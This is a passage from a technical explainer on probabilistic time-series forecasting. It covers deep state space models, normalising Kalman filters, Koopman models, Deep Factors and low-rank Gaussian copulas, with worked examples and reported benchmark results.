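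½ · Σ_t [log(2π) + log r_t + e_t² / r_t]

The loss is the ordinary Gaussian log loss, applied to each one-step forecast in turn. It is exact even though the states are unknown. If an observation is missing, the filter skips the update for that step, as *Modified Bryson-Frazier Smoothing and Hyperparameter Learning for Temporal Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) explains, and the loss has no term for that observation.

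### Exponential smoothing and ES-RNN

If the two noise variances stay constant over time, the gain in the level model settles at about 0.48, whatever the starting variance. The filter then moves the level by 48% of each forecast error. This is exponential smoothing, except that the state space model also gives a distribution for each forecast.

ES-RNN, the hybrid that won the M4 competition in 2018, combines exponential smoothing with a recurrent network. Lim and Zohren (2020), in *Time Series Forecasting With Deep Learning*, give its forecast for k steps ahead as

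ŷ_{t+k} = l_t · γ_{t+k} · exp(network output)

where l_t is the level and γ is a seasonal factor. Smoothing formulas update both, using coefficients specific to each series, and the shared network supplies what they miss. With a level of 100, a seasonal factor of 1.2 and a network output of 0.05, the forecast is 126. Because the smoothing part absorbs the scale and trend of each series, the network needs less preprocessing of its inputs. Lim and Zohren class ES-RNN as a non-probabilistic hybrid, since these equations give a single number, and contrast it with the model of Rangapuram and colleagues, in which the network sets the parameters of a distribution.

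### Deep State Space Models

Rangapuram and colleagues let the parameters change at every step:

l_t = F_t · l_{t−1} + g_t · ε_t

y_t = a_t · l_{t−1} + b_t + σ_t · ε_t

Here ε_t is standard Gaussian noise, g_t sets the size of the innovation, σ_t sets the size of the observation noise, and b_t is an offset. The modeller chooses a structure for the state, such as a level with day-of-week effects. According to *Deep Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filters for Time Series Forecasting* (Kurle, Rangapuram and colleagues, 2020), this structure fixes F_t and a_t in practice, so the network mainly sets the noise levels and the initial state.

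Sequence layers such as S4 and Mamba are also called state space models, and *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) uses the term for a forecaster built from such layers. The hidden state of these layers is a deterministic function of the inputs, so they can serve as a backbone but do not output a distribution by themselves.

Training takes four steps:

1. An LSTM reads the covariates of a series, such as the price, the day of the week and the product category.
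2. A last layer turns its output at each time step into the parameters, with functions that keep the standard deviations positive.
3. The Kalman filter runs through the observed series with these parameters and returns the log-likelihood loss.
4. Software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them.

The last step works because the filter consists of matrix operations that a deep learning library can differentiate. The LSTM's weights are the same for all series, which makes this a global model.

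The network can reduce the influence of an unusual week on later forecasts by raising the noise variance. Suppose the shop's level is 106.4 with variance 5.76, and a promotion next week leads the network to raise the offset to 40 and the noise variance from 9 to 36. The level's variance grows to 9.76 by next week, so the sales forecast has mean 146.4 and variance 9.76 + 36 = 45.76. The gain is 0.21, so if the shop sells 160 units, the level rises by 2.9. With the usual noise variance, it would have risen by 7.1.

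To forecast, the model filters the known history, draws a final state from the resulting distribution, and applies the two equations repeatedly to produce a sample path. The exact joint distribution over the horizon is a multivariate Gaussian, but Rangapuram and colleagues find samples more convenient.

### What the filter makes easier

Unlike DeepAR, which feeds each past value into its network, Deep State Space Models use past values only in the filter. Rangapuram and colleagues claim several advantages for this. A noisy observation has a limited effect, because the filter weighs it against the noise variance. Missing values do not have to be filled in. The network also runs only once for the whole forecast, whereas DeepAR's runs once for every path. Each path still needs the linear equations, but these take much less computation.

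Skipping missing values can introduce bias. If a retailer treats out-of-stock weeks as missing, for example, the estimated level can still be too low, because products tend to run out when demand is high.

The researchers also call the model interpretable, since an analyst can inspect and change each series' parameters. This applies to the state space part, not the network. An analyst can see that the model forecasts high sales on Saturdays and a noisy December, but not why the network produced those parameter values.

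### What it rules out

The noise is Gaussian, so forecasts are symmetric and can go below zero. The dynamics are linear, so the state cannot, for instance, grow quickly and then level off unless the network uses the covariates to set parameters that produce this pattern. Rangapuram and colleagues consider linearity reasonable because most nonlinear effects in forecasting come from interventions such as promotions, which covariates can represent.

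A run of large errors also cannot widen the next forecast interval, whereas in DeepAR it could. The Kalman filter's variances depend only on the parameters, and here the parameters depend only on the covariates. In the level model, for example, the updated variance is 5.76 whether the shop sells 110 units or 150. This restriction is a serious drawback for a series whose volatility rises without warning, such as a share price.

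The network also can't distinguish two series with identical covariates, so Rangapuram and colleagues gave it the index of each series as an input. A new series has no trained index, so its starting level and noise have to come from other covariates, such as the product category, until the filter has enough observations to correct the level.

### Recovering known parameters

Rangapuram and colleagues first checked whether training finds the right parameters when the data come from the model itself. They generated five groups of daily series with day-of-week effects. Each group had its own starting effects and innovation sizes, but the observation noise was the same for all. The network received the group number and four weeks of data for each series, and had to output the parameters for those four weeks and the following two.

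As the number of series per group rose from 20 to 40 to 140, the estimates moved steadily closer to the true values. The network recovered the seven starting effects exactly. The observation noise and the uncertainty of the starting state were the hardest to recover, and the starting-state uncertainty converged to a constant in every run. Both affect the width of the forecasts, so the test is stronger evidence for the model's means than for its intervals. The test also cannot show that the parameters are meaningful on real data, which do not come from a linear Gaussian model.

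### Forecasts from a few weeks of data

The main argument for a built-in structure is that the network has less to learn. To test this, Rangapuram and colleagues trained their model on only two, three or four weeks of hourly data and forecast the next seven days. The data covered the electricity use of 370 customers and the occupancy of 963 motorway lanes around San Francisco. They compared the model with DeepAR and with automatic versions of two classical methods, ARIMA and exponential smoothing (ETS). Their model's state had 31 components, one for each hour of the day and each day of the week. The table gives the normalised quantile losses at levels 0.5 and 0.9.

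| Dataset | Method | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | ARIMA | 0.283 / 0.109 | 0.291 / 0.112 | 0.30 / 0.11 |
| Electricity | ETS | 0.121 / 0.101 | 0.130 / 0.110 | 0.13 / 0.11 |
| Electricity | DeepAR | 0.153 / 0.147 | 0.147 / 0.132 | 0.125 / 0.080 |
| Electricity | Deep State Space | 0.087 / 0.05 | 0.085 / 0.052 | 0.085 / 0.057 |
| Traffic | ARIMA | 0.492 / 0.280 | 0.492 / 0.289 | 0.501 / 0.298 |
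| Traffic | ETS | 0.621 / 0.650 | 0.509 / 0.529 | 0.532 / 0.60 |
| Traffic | DeepAR | 0.177 / 0.153 | 0.126 / 0.096 | 0.219 / 0.138 |
| Traffic | Deep State Space | 0.168 / 0.117 | 0.170 / 0.113 | 0.168 / 0.114 |

With two weeks of electricity data, the state space model's loss was 43% lower than DeepAR's at the median and 66% lower at the 0.9 quantile. With four weeks, the gaps were 32% and 29%. DeepAR improved as the data grew, while the state space model barely changed, as one would expect if the prescribed daily and weekly pattern accounts for most of its accuracy.

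The traffic results are harder to interpret. DeepAR was better with three weeks of data and much worse with four. More data should not hurt this much, so chance differences between training runs or test weeks probably play a large part.

Both networks learned from hundreds of series at once, so "small data" here means short histories, not few series. In forecasts made one day at a time over a week, DeepAR had slightly lower median losses on both datasets, at 0.075 against 0.083 on electricity and 0.161 against 0.167 on traffic.

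On four other datasets the results varied:

| Dataset | ARIMA | ETS | DeepAR | Deep State Space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4, hourly | 0.052 / 0.035 | 0.054 / 0.027 | 0.090 / 0.030 | 0.044 / 0.027 |
| Car parts, monthly | 1.644 / 1.066 | 1.639 / 1.009 | 1.273 / 1.086 | 1.470 / 0.935 |
| Tourism, monthly | 0.100 / 0.058 | 0.093 / 0.054 | 0.107 / 0.059 | 0.138 / 0.067 |
| Tourism, quarterly | 0.124 / 0.062 | 0.105 / 0.055 | 0.110 / 0.062 | 0.098 / 0.047 |

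Deep State Space Models were the best or nearly the best on hourly M4 and quarterly tourism data. On monthly tourism data they were the worst of the four, with a median loss 48% above that of ETS, even though a trend and a yearly pattern seem well suited to such series. The car parts data consists of sparse counts, which a Gaussian suits poorly. Every method had a median loss above 1 on this data, so forecasting zero everywhere would have beaten them all on that measure.

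### The reviewers' objections

In a review published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer of the paper by Rangapuram and colleagues asked why the network does not also receive past values, as DeepAR's does, and whether including them would make the parameters impossible to identify. The published paper presents the omission as an advantage but does not test this claim.

The same reviewer pointed out that the quantile loss scores each time step separately, while the model is meant to forecast whole trajectories. The experiments therefore do not test the joint distribution, arguably the best reason to use a state space model. The reviewer also asked for a linear state space model with fixed parameters as a baseline, which would show how much the network adds, and for a version without recurrence. The published paper includes neither. Another reviewer doubted the claim of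 interpretability, because the LSTM's mapping from covariates to parameters may be too complex to understand. Two reviewers raised their scores after the researchers added experiments.

Kurle and colleagues, a team that overlapped with the original one, later retested the model on five public datasets using the CRPS. As in the earlier results, DeepAR did better at short horizons, with lower error on all five datasets when the models forecast a day or a month at a time and received new data in between. In a single long forecast of 168 hours or 150 days, Deep State Space Models had lower error on four of the five. The largest gap was on Wikipedia page views, where they scored 0.338 and DeepAR scored 0.855, but DeepAR's score had a standard deviation of 0.552 over three runs, so at least one run probably failed. The difference was clearer on solar power, at 0.379 against 0.440.

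### Normalising Kalman filters

A retailer can already get skewed forecasts from a Gaussian state space model by running it on the logarithm of sales. de Bézenac, Rangapuram and colleagues (2020), in *Normalizing Kalman Filters for Multivariate Time Series Analysis*, replace the logarithm with a transformation that the model learns. The state equation stays linear, but the observation becomes

y_t = f(a · l_t + v_t)

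where f is a normalising flow. To filter, the model computes z_t = f⁻¹(y_t) and runs the ordinary Kalman filter on z_t. The likelihood is the filter's likelihood for z_t times the flow's usual stretching factor. Everything remains exact, and the flow can also mix many series, so that the model learns their dependence.

The exact calculation requires the noise v_t to enter before f. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of *Normalizing Kalman Filters* objected that this can fail when the real error comes after f, as with a faulty sensor. Suppose f is a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and z is −5, so the true y is almost 0. If the sensor adds 0.2, inverting the sigmoid gives a z of about −1.4, and the filter treats a small measurement error as a large change in z.

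De Bézenac and colleagues compared the model with and without the flow. Without it, the model reduces to Deep State Space Models. The table gives the CRPS for the sum of all series in a dataset, after normalising each series.

| Model | Exchange rates | Solar | Electricity | Wikipedia | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical state space model, no network | 0.005 | 0.900 | 0.880 | failed | 0.350 |
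| Deep State Space | 0.005 | 0.415 | 0.026 | 0.082 | 0.123 |
| With a flow for each series | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.018 | 0.068 | 0.102 |
| With a flow across series | 0.005 | 0.320 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| DeepAR | 0.006 | 0.336 | 0.023 | 0.127 | 0.055 |
| GP-Copula | 0.007 | 0.363 | 0.024 | 0.092 | 0.051 |

The first two rows partly supply the baseline missing from the 2018 paper, and they suggest that the network helps a great deal. But the classical model also tries to estimate the links among hundreds of series, so it differs from the network version in more than having fixed parameters.

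A separate flow for each series lowered the error on electricity by 31% and on traffic by 17%. Mixing the series clearly helped only on solar power, as one reviewer noted. On traffic, DeepAR and GP-Copula (a recurrent network that links the series through a Gaussian copula) had about half the error of any state space model. Adding the flow did not close this gap, so the cause may be something other than Gaussian noise, perhaps that the network does not receive recent values. The reviewers also questioned the paper's very small reported standard deviations. GP-Copula's results differed from those in its original paper by far more than these standard deviations would explain.

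De Bézenac and colleagues then removed between 10% and 90% of the electricity data at random. The error of the normalising Kalman filter rose more slowly than those of DeepAR and GP-Copula, and its forecasts remained good with 90% of the data missing. This dataset has a strong, regular pattern, which suits a model with a built-in seasonal state. The version that mixes series can skip a time step if all its values are missing. If only some values are missing, that version has no exact solution, but a model with a separate flow for each series does.

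The flow also makes the hidden state harder to interpret. If every value of the state is doubled and f halves its input, the forecasts stay the same, so the data no longer determine the state space parameters. De Bézenac and colleagues call this the main drawback.

### Nonlinear dynamics

When the state itself evolves nonlinearly, the Kalman filter no longer gives the exact likelihood. Li, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Deep State Space Model for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, use variational inference, which maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead. Neural networks set the mean and variance of the next state and the parameters of the observation, which can follow any chosen distribution. An additional network, the inference network, guesses the state from the data. With z_t as the state, the bound is

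Σ_t ( E_q[log p(y_t | z_t)] − KL(q(z_t) ‖ p(z_t | z_{t−1})) )

where q is the inference network's distribution for the state and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term rewards states that explain the observation. The second penalises states that the transition model would not have predicted. Training draws a state from q at each step, computes the bound, and adjusts all the networks together. The bound equals the log-likelihood only if q is the exact distribution of the states given the data, so a poor inference network can lead to poor parameters.

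The model also accepts uncertain covariates. If tomorrow's temperature is itself a forecast, each sample path uses a different draw of it, which widens the sales forecast. Li and colleagues' equations feed each sampled observation back into the recurrent network, so every path needs its own run, although they repeat the claim that the network runs only once for all paths.

Kurle and colleagues keep more of the exact calculation. In their model a hidden switch selects a blend of several linear models at each step. Given the switches, the rest is linear and Gaussian, so the Kalman filter handles it exactly, and only the switches need sampling. They tested this with a prescribed seasonal state and with unrestricted matrices, and compared it with a Kalman variational autoencoder, which also learns unrestricted matrices. These are the CRPS values for the shorter forecasts:

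| Model | State | Exchange rates | Solar | Electricity | Traffic | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep State Space | Seasonal | 0.010 | 0.379 | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.296 |
| Switching | Seasonal | 0.007 | 0.355 | 0.070 | 0.148 | 0.248 |
| Switching | Unrestricted | 0.009 | 0.369 | 0.138 | 0.136 | 0.217 |
| Kalman autoencoder | Unrestricted | 0.009 | 0.384 | 0.296 | 0.179 | 0.245 |

On electricity, prescribing the daily and weekly pattern mattered far more than adding switches. On Wikipedia page views, the unrestricted switching model did best. In the single long forecast, the seasonal switching model beat Deep State Space Models on only two of the five datasets, and on traffic its error was 57% higher. A modeller who knows the seasonal pattern should therefore try the simpler model before adding switches.

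### Koopman models

Several recent models make the dynamics linear by changing how they represent the state. According to Koopman theory, a nonlinear system follows linear dynamics when described by suitable functions of its state, though this may take infinitely many functions. *K²VAE* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) approximates this with a network that maps each block of observations to a vector and a matrix that moves the vector forward one block at a time. The model fits one part of the matrix to the current series by least squares and learns the other part from all the training data.

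Because the approximation is imperfect, the model refines these forecasts with steps that have the form of a Kalman filter. It then samples from the resulting Gaussian, and a decoder network turns each sample into the mean and standard deviation of the forecast. Training uses a variational bound like that of Li and colleagues, plus a penalty for errors in reconstructing the history.

Unlike ordinary filtering, the refinement in K²VAE uses the model's own linear forecasts in place of future observations, which are not yet available. A Kalman update reduces the variance because an observation adds information, but these forecasts add none about the future. In the level model, updating at every future step would hold the variance of the level near 4.3, whereas without updates it should reach 405.76 after 100 steps. Training can compensate, since it adjusts the filter's matrices and the decoder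 sets its own standard deviation. Even so, the filter's variance is not a reliable measure of the uncertainty that has built up over the horizon.

The K²VAE paper compares its model with 11 others, including TimeGrad and point forecasters with Gaussian heads, on nine datasets at horizons of up to 720 steps. K²VAE had the lowest CRPS on all nine datasets at the longest horizon. Its lead over the next best model was between 0.3% and 8% on eight of them and 46% on the ninth, electricity. However, its lead in absolute error on electricity was only 13%. The leads on the two measures are much closer on the other datasets, so the electricity result is worth checking.

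The filter-like part seems to contribute to this. Removing it raised the CRPS from 0.294 to 0.398 on 15-minute transformer temperatures at 720 steps, but only from 0.367 to 0.375 on solar power at 24 steps.

By November 2026, a newer model had outperformed K²VAE at short horizons. *Koopman Generative Operators for Efficient Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) reports CRPS scores of 0.104, 0.092 and 0.228 on three sets of transformer temperatures, compared with 0.135, 0.122 and 0.256 for K²VAE.

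*Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition* (2026) also trains without a likelihood. Its networks receive random noise along with the data, so repeated runs give different trajectories, and training minimises the CRPS of those trajectories. Another CRPS term compares the trajectories in the space where the dynamics are meant to be linear. Without this term, the networks that map into and out of that space could learn part of the dynamics themselves, and the linear model would no longer describe how the system evolves.

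## Sharing factors across many series

A retailer planning warehouse space needs the distribution of total sales across many products. As with totals over several days, separate forecasts do not determine this distribution, because it also depends on how the products' sales vary together. A factor model describes the dependence between products using a few series that they all share.

### The classical dynamic factor model

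In its simplest form, the model has K factors, collected in a list g_t, and two equations:

g_t = A · g_{t−1} + u_t

y_{i,t} = w_i · g_t + e_{i,t}

The random shock u_t changes the factors, w_i contains the weights of series i, and the noise e_{i,t} affects only that series. This is a state space model in which all the series share one hidden state, so the Kalman filter applies. A shock to a factor affects every series with a nonzero weight on it, so the forecast errors of two series i and j have covariance w_i · P · w_j, where P is the covariance matrix of the factor forecast errors.

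Econometricians have used such models for decades. Wang and colleagues point out that the theory mostly assumes normal, stationary data, and that its guarantees often don't hold for other distributions.

### Deep Factors

Their own model, Deep Factors, replaces the linear equation for the factors with recurrent networks:

g_{k,t} = RNN_k(x_t), for k = 1, …, K

f_{i,t} = w_{i,1} · g_{1,t} + … + w_{i,K} · g_{K,t}

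u_{i,t} = f_{i,t} + r_{i,t}

y_{i,t} ~ p(y | u_{i,t})

The networks' only inputs are covariates x_t, such as the hour and the day of the week. Each series has its own learned weights w_i. All the randomness comes from the local part r_i, a separate random model for each series, and from the observation distribution p, which may be a Gaussian or a count distribution.

Suppose that a shop sells two products, that the two factors have the values 50 and 10 next Saturday, and that the local noise is Gaussian:

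| | Weights | Expected sales | Standard deviation of local noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 2 and 1 | 2 × 50 + 1 × 10 = 110 | 6 |
| Product B | 1 and 3 | 1 × 50 + 3 × 10 = 80 | 8 |

Total sales have mean 190 and variance 36 + 64 = 100, so their 0.9 quantile is 202.8.

The data do not determine the individual factors, so they do not justify calling the first one ordinary trade and the second a holiday effect. Doubling a factor and halving its weights leaves every forecast unchanged, and so does mixing the factors and adjusting the weights to match. On artificial data, Wang and colleagues recovered roughly the right space of factor combinations but not the exact factors.

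If all series share the same covariates, the networks compute the factors once for all of them. Wang and colleagues compared this design, without its random part, with an ordinary recurrent network that received the weights and covariates together. With about the same number of parameters, the factor version had lower errors on electricity data, and its running time grew more slowly. But a new series has no learned weights, and in one example the model failed to forecast taxi pick-ups in a new location.

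### The theorem on exchangeable series

Series are exchangeable if relabelling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as for customers about whom nothing is known in advance. Wang and colleagues motivate the split into shared and local parts with a theorem: the distribution of N exchangeable series has the form

p(y) = ∫ ∏_t p(g_t | g_{1:t−1}) ∏_i p(y_{i,t} | y_{i,1:t−1}, g_t) dg

Once the shared series g is known, the individual series are independent. The proof first applies de Finetti's theorem, which represents exchangeable objects as independent draws given some hidden quantity. The proof then splits each distribution into time steps.

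De Finetti's theorem strictly requires infinitely many exchangeable series. Two shops that divide a fixed 100 customers between them are exchangeable, but their customer counts are negatively correlated. Identically distributed series that are independent given g can never be negatively correlated, so a shared series cannot account for this case. With a large finite number of series, the representation holds approximately.

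The theorem also does not show that a few factors are enough, or that they should enter as a weighted sum. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem holds trivially if g_t contains the whole of g. Most importantly, g is random in the theorem, and the integral averages over its possible values. Deep Factors does not need this integral because its factors are fixed functions of the covariates. Wang and colleagues fixed them to avoid a computationally demanding calculation involving all the series at once.

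### Three local models

With Gaussian observations, each of the three local models has an exact likelihood:

| Local model | Random part r_i | Likelihood of series i |
|---|---|---|
| Noise network | Independent Gaussian noise, with its size set by a small recurrent network | Product of Gaussian densities of y_{i,t} − f_{i,t} |
| State space | A level and a damped trend that drift randomly | Kalman filter applied to y_i − f_i |
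| Gaussian process | Jointly Gaussian values at all time steps | Multivariate Gaussian with mean f_i and covariance K_i + σ_i²I |

A Gaussian process uses a kernel function to set the covariance between any two time steps, usually higher for steps with similar inputs. These covariances form the matrix K_i. *Deep Factors with Gaussian Processes for Forecasting* (Maddix, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduced this version. Computing its exact likelihood takes time proportional to the cube of the series length, which is manageable for a week of hourly data but slow for several years of it.

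The local models differ in how they respond to recent errors. If sales have been 20 above the shared part for three days, the state space model and the Gaussian process can add some of that excess to their forecasts. The noise network cannot, because neither it nor the factor networks receive past sales, so recent errors change its forecast only when the modeller retrains it. Wang and colleagues describe its noise as correlated through the recurrent network, but in their equations the network sets only the size of the noise, and the draws are independent over time.

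**Counts.** Suppose that sales follow a Poisson distribution with rate log(1 + exp(u_{i,t})). The likelihood then has no formula, so Wang and colleagues use variational inference, as in nonlinear state space models, and maximise a lower bound:

E_q[log p(y_i | u_i) + log p(u_i) − log q(u_i | y_i)] ≤ log p(y_i)

Here q is the inference network's distribution for u_i. The middle term is the Gaussian likelihood from the table, with u_i in place of y_i. The Kalman filter therefore still handles the hidden level and trend exactly, and only u_i needs sampling. The calculation runs separately for each series, so it is easy to parallelise.

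### Can the forecast errors be correlated?

In the noise-network version with Gaussian observations, the forecast error of series i is simply r_{i,t}, since the shared part f_{i,t} is a fixed number once the covariates and weights are known. The model draws the local parts independently, so for two different series

Cov(y_{i,t}, y_{j,t}) = Cov(r_{i,t}, r_{j,t}) = 0

The same holds for the other local models and for counts. Training maximises the sum of log p(y_i) over the series, which also treats them as independent. Deep Factors can therefore forecast that two products will both sell well on a holiday, but not that both will exceed their forecasts together. Wang and colleagues mention an advertising campaign that raises demand for several products as a dependence worth modelling, but their model can represent a future campaign only if the covariates include it.

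Suppose the factors in the example are in fact uncertain, with independent forecast errors of standard deviation 4 and 2. Product A's variance is 2² × 16 + 1² × 4 + 36 = 104, and product B's is 116 by the same calculation. Their covariance is 2 × 1 × 16 + 1 × 3 × 4 = 44. A well-trained Deep Factors model would match both variances by enlarging the local noise, but it would still set the covariance to zero.

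| | Correlation of errors | Standard deviation of total | 0.9 quantile of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random factors | 0.40 | 17.5 | 212.5 |
| Fixed factors, larger local noise | 0 | 14.8 | 209.0 |

A shop that planned for total sales of 209 would fall short 14% of the time instead of 10%. The gap widens with more products. If 100 products each have a standard deviation of 10 and every pair has a correlation of 0.4, the total has a standard deviation of 637, compared with 100 if their sales were independent.

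### Results for Deep Factors

The published experiments could not reveal this problem, because they score each series separately. Wang and colleagues trained the noise-network version, with ten factors, on one week of hourly data. They compared it with DeepAR, MQ-RNN and Prophet, a classical model that adds up trend, seasonal and holiday effects. The table gives the normalised quantile loss of the median for horizons of 72 and 24 hours:

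| Dataset | DeepAR | Prophet | MQ-RNN | Deep Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (370 series) | 0.216 / 0.272 | 0.149 / 0.124 | 0.204 / 0.185 | 0.101 / 0.112 |
| Traffic (963) | 0.337 / 0.296 | 0.457 / 0.380 | 0.383 / 0.331 | 0.190 / 0.225 |
| Taxi pick-ups (140) | 0.468 / 0.390 | 0.397 / 0.328 | 0.418 / 0.358 | 0.212 / 0.239 |
| Uber pick-ups (114) | 0.417 / 0.353 | 0.441 / 0.468 | 0.730 / 0.879 | 0.344 / 0.425 |

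Deep Factors had the lowest loss in seven of the eight comparisons, but the models were untuned. In the appendix, a larger, tuned DeepAR scored 0.118 on electricity at 72 hours, close to Deep Factors' 0.101, and had a slightly lower loss at level 0.9 (0.042 against 0.049). The fairer conclusion is that Deep Factors matched DeepAR with far fewer parameters. Deep Factors also had a higher loss at 24 hours than at 72 on every dataset, perhaps partly because a model that ignores recent values gains little from a shorter horizon.

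The evidence on the local models is limited. Across 50 runs of the 24-hour electricity task, the noise network had a median loss of 0.144 and the state space version 0.153, a small difference given the spread between runs. Maddix and colleagues report a loss of 0.103 for the Gaussian process on the same task, and 0.131 on traffic. But their DeepAR baseline scored 0.132 on electricity, half its loss in the later paper, so the two sets of results are hardly comparable. The taxi and Uber data are counts, but Wang and colleagues used a Gaussian for them too, and tried the variational method only on artificial data.

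### The low-rank Gaussian copula

Salinas, Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues (2019), in *High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with Low-Rank Gaussian Copula Processes*, keep the shared shocks random. Their model, GP-Copula, forecasts each time step as follows:

1. An LSTM with the same weights for every series reads each series separately and produces its state.
2. Linear layers turn the state and a learned vector for the series into a mean μ_i, a noise variance d_i and a list of r weights v_i. A softplus keeps d_i positive.
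3. The model draws a value for every series jointly from a Gaussian with means μ_i and covariance Σ = D + VVᵀ, where D holds the noise variances and each row of V holds one series' weights.
4. It converts each value to a quantile level and reads off the sales figure at that level from the series' own last 100 observations.

The covariance comes from a factor model. To sample from it, we draw r standard normal shocks s that all the series share, then compute μ + Vs and add independent noise to each series. If the rows of V are (8, 2) and (4, 6) and the noise variances are 36 and 64, Σ has the variances 104 and 116 and the covariance 44 from the shop example. The weights in V can have opposite signs, so the errors for two products that compete for the same customers can be negatively correlated.

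A full covariance matrix for 963 traffic lanes has 464,166 distinct entries. With r = 10, D and V need only 10,593. The likelihood is also cheap to compute, because the large matrix reduces to a small one, C = I + VᵀD⁻¹V, with r rows and columns:

log|Σ| = log|C| + Σ_i log d_i

eᵀΣ⁻¹e = Σ_i e_i²/d_i − bᵀC⁻¹b, where b = VᵀD⁻¹e

Here e is the vector of errors on the Gaussian scale. The computation grows like Nr² + r³ instead of N³, so doubling the number of series N roughly doubles the computation instead of multiplying it by eight. Training needs only 20 randomly chosen series at a time, since any subset of jointly Gaussian variables is also jointly Gaussian.

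The conversion in step 4 handles skewed data and series of very different sizes, but it assumes each series keeps the same distribution over time. A forecast cannot go beyond the range of the last 100 observations, so Salinas and colleagues recommend removing trends first.

### Did the correlation help?

Salinas and colleagues scored the sum of all series by its CRPS. The table gives the number of series in each dataset:

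| Model | Exchange rates (8) | Solar (137) | Electricity (370) | Traffic (963) | Taxi (1,214) | Wikipedia (2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear vector autoregression | 0.010 | 0.524 | 0.031 | 0.144 | 0.292 | 3.400 |
| One LSTM for all series, independent noise | 0.008 | 0.391 | 0.025 | 0.087 | 0.506 | 0.133 |
| One LSTM for all series, low-rank copula | 0.007 | 0.319 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
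| Separate states, low-rank, mean scaling | 0.009 | 0.368 | 0.022 | 0.079 | 0.183 | 1.483 |
| GP-Copula | 0.007 | 0.337 | 0.024 | 0.078 | 0.208 | 0.086 |

GP-Copula was the best or close to the best on every dataset. On traffic it had 44,000 parameters, while a single LSTM for all series had 1.1 million with a low-rank covariance and 38 million with a full one. The full-covariance versions failed even on the eight exchange rates, where the matrix is tiny, so unstable training probably contributed to the failures as much as size did.

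These results do not isolate the benefit of correlated errors, because the researchers did not test GP-Copula with independent noise. One LSTM for all series with independent noise was the nearest substitute, and it came close to GP-Copula on four datasets. Its sample paths still become correlated after the first step, because every draw feeds into a state that all the series share. In a later comparison by de Bézenac and colleagues, DeepAR had a slightly lower error than GP-Copula for the sum on three of five datasets.

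On the electricity dataset, most of the improvement from raising the rank came by rank 8. The log-likelihood loss on test data fell from −291 at rank 1 to −334 at rank 8 and −342 at rank 32, then rose to −238 at rank 256 as the model overfitted. The researchers' reimplementation changed the score for the sum of the series by more than many of the differences between models. On traffic, the score went from 0.078 to 0.050.

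Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FaCoDiff*, supply the missing test. Their model uses a low-rank covariance for the noise in a diffusion model. Simply adding VVᵀ to a diagonal matrix would also widen each series' noise distribution, so they shrink the diagonal to compensate. If v_i is the intended noise variance of series i and f_i its list of factor weights, the remaining independent variance is v_i / (1 + ‖f_i‖²), and the correlation between the noise in two series is

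f_i · f_j / √((1 + ‖f_i‖²)(1 + ‖f_j‖²))

Li and colleagues trained matched versions of a model with and without the factors on solar power and weather data. The factors cut the CRPS for forecasts of the sum across series by 20–22% on solar power and 2–7% on weather, depending on the other settings. They improved these forecasts in 23 of 24 pairs of runs. The gain is plausibly larger on solar power because plants in the same region share clouds.

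On the solar data, DeepVAR, an older recurrent model with a low-rank Gaussian output, had the worst CRPS for single series of the six models tested, at 0.504 against 0.185 for FaCoDiff. Yet it had the second-best variogram score across series, ahead of four diffusion models that forecast each series much better. A good score on single series is therefore a poor guide to how well a model captures the dependence between them. FaCoDiff treats forecast steps as independent given the history, so it is better suited to forecasting totals across products on one day than totals over a week.

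Other researchers have continued the copula approach. *A dynamic copula model for probabilistic forecasting of non-Gaussian multivariate time series* (2025) estimates dependence from the ranks of the observations, which stay the same under any increasing transformation of a series. *Probabilistic Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Diffusion Copulas* (2026) first models each financial asset's returns separately, then learns the dependence between them.

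### Pretrained models that attend across series

Chronos-2 shares information between series without explicit factors. Its layers alternate between attention over time within a series and group attention, which combines information from related series at the same point in time. Ansari and colleagues trained it on artificial groups of series with known links, some immediate and some delayed. On the 100 tasks in fev-bench, group attention raised the model's average improvement over a seasonal naive forecast by 4.1 percentage points.

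The output is still a separate set of quantiles for each series and time step. Another product's recent sales can shift or narrow a forecast, but the quantiles do not show how likely both products are to exceed their forecasts together. Yao and colleagues classify TimesFM-3 and Toto 2.0 in the same way. The models resemble Deep Factors in this respect, but unlike Deep Factors, they can respond to recent values.

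Pretrained models also use shared factors imperfectly. In *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) generated a target series from one hidden factor and gave five pretrained models several noisy measurements of that factor. Each measurement had a correlation of 0.75 with the factor, and the average of eight has a correlation of 0.95, so extra series should help. TimesFM-3 kept improving as the number of measurements grew, but Chronos-2's gain shrank after a point and TiRex-2 gained little. Adding irrelevant series made TiRex-2's forecasts worse immediately and Chronos-2's worse when there were more of them.

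A classical state space model, fitted only to the same history, came close to the best possible accuracy, and irrelevant series barely reduced that accuracy. Because the model assumed the right kind of structure, the test shows that the history contained the necessary information, but not that classical models would win on real data. On three real tasks, the researchers also fed each pretrained model its own median forecasts of the covariates as if they were known. This worsened the quantile loss and made the intervals cover fewer outcomes. Treating an uncertain shared factor as fixed carries the same risk.

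A user can add dependence between series afterwards with a Gaussian copula. Choi and colleagues also paired samples across series, using correlations estimated from the history. With 100 sample paths, this improved the variogram score across series by 4.7% on average, and the score improved on 11 of 14 datasets. Assigning the correlations to the wrong series gave worse results, as did using the same correlation for all pairs. The gain was much smaller than the 22% from adding dependence over time.

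PathFM, Yao and colleagues' model, needs no copula because it generates the paths of all series in a group together. But its path benchmark scores each series separately, so its good results there are not evidence that it models the dependence between series correctly.

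## Checking and repairing the forecast distributions

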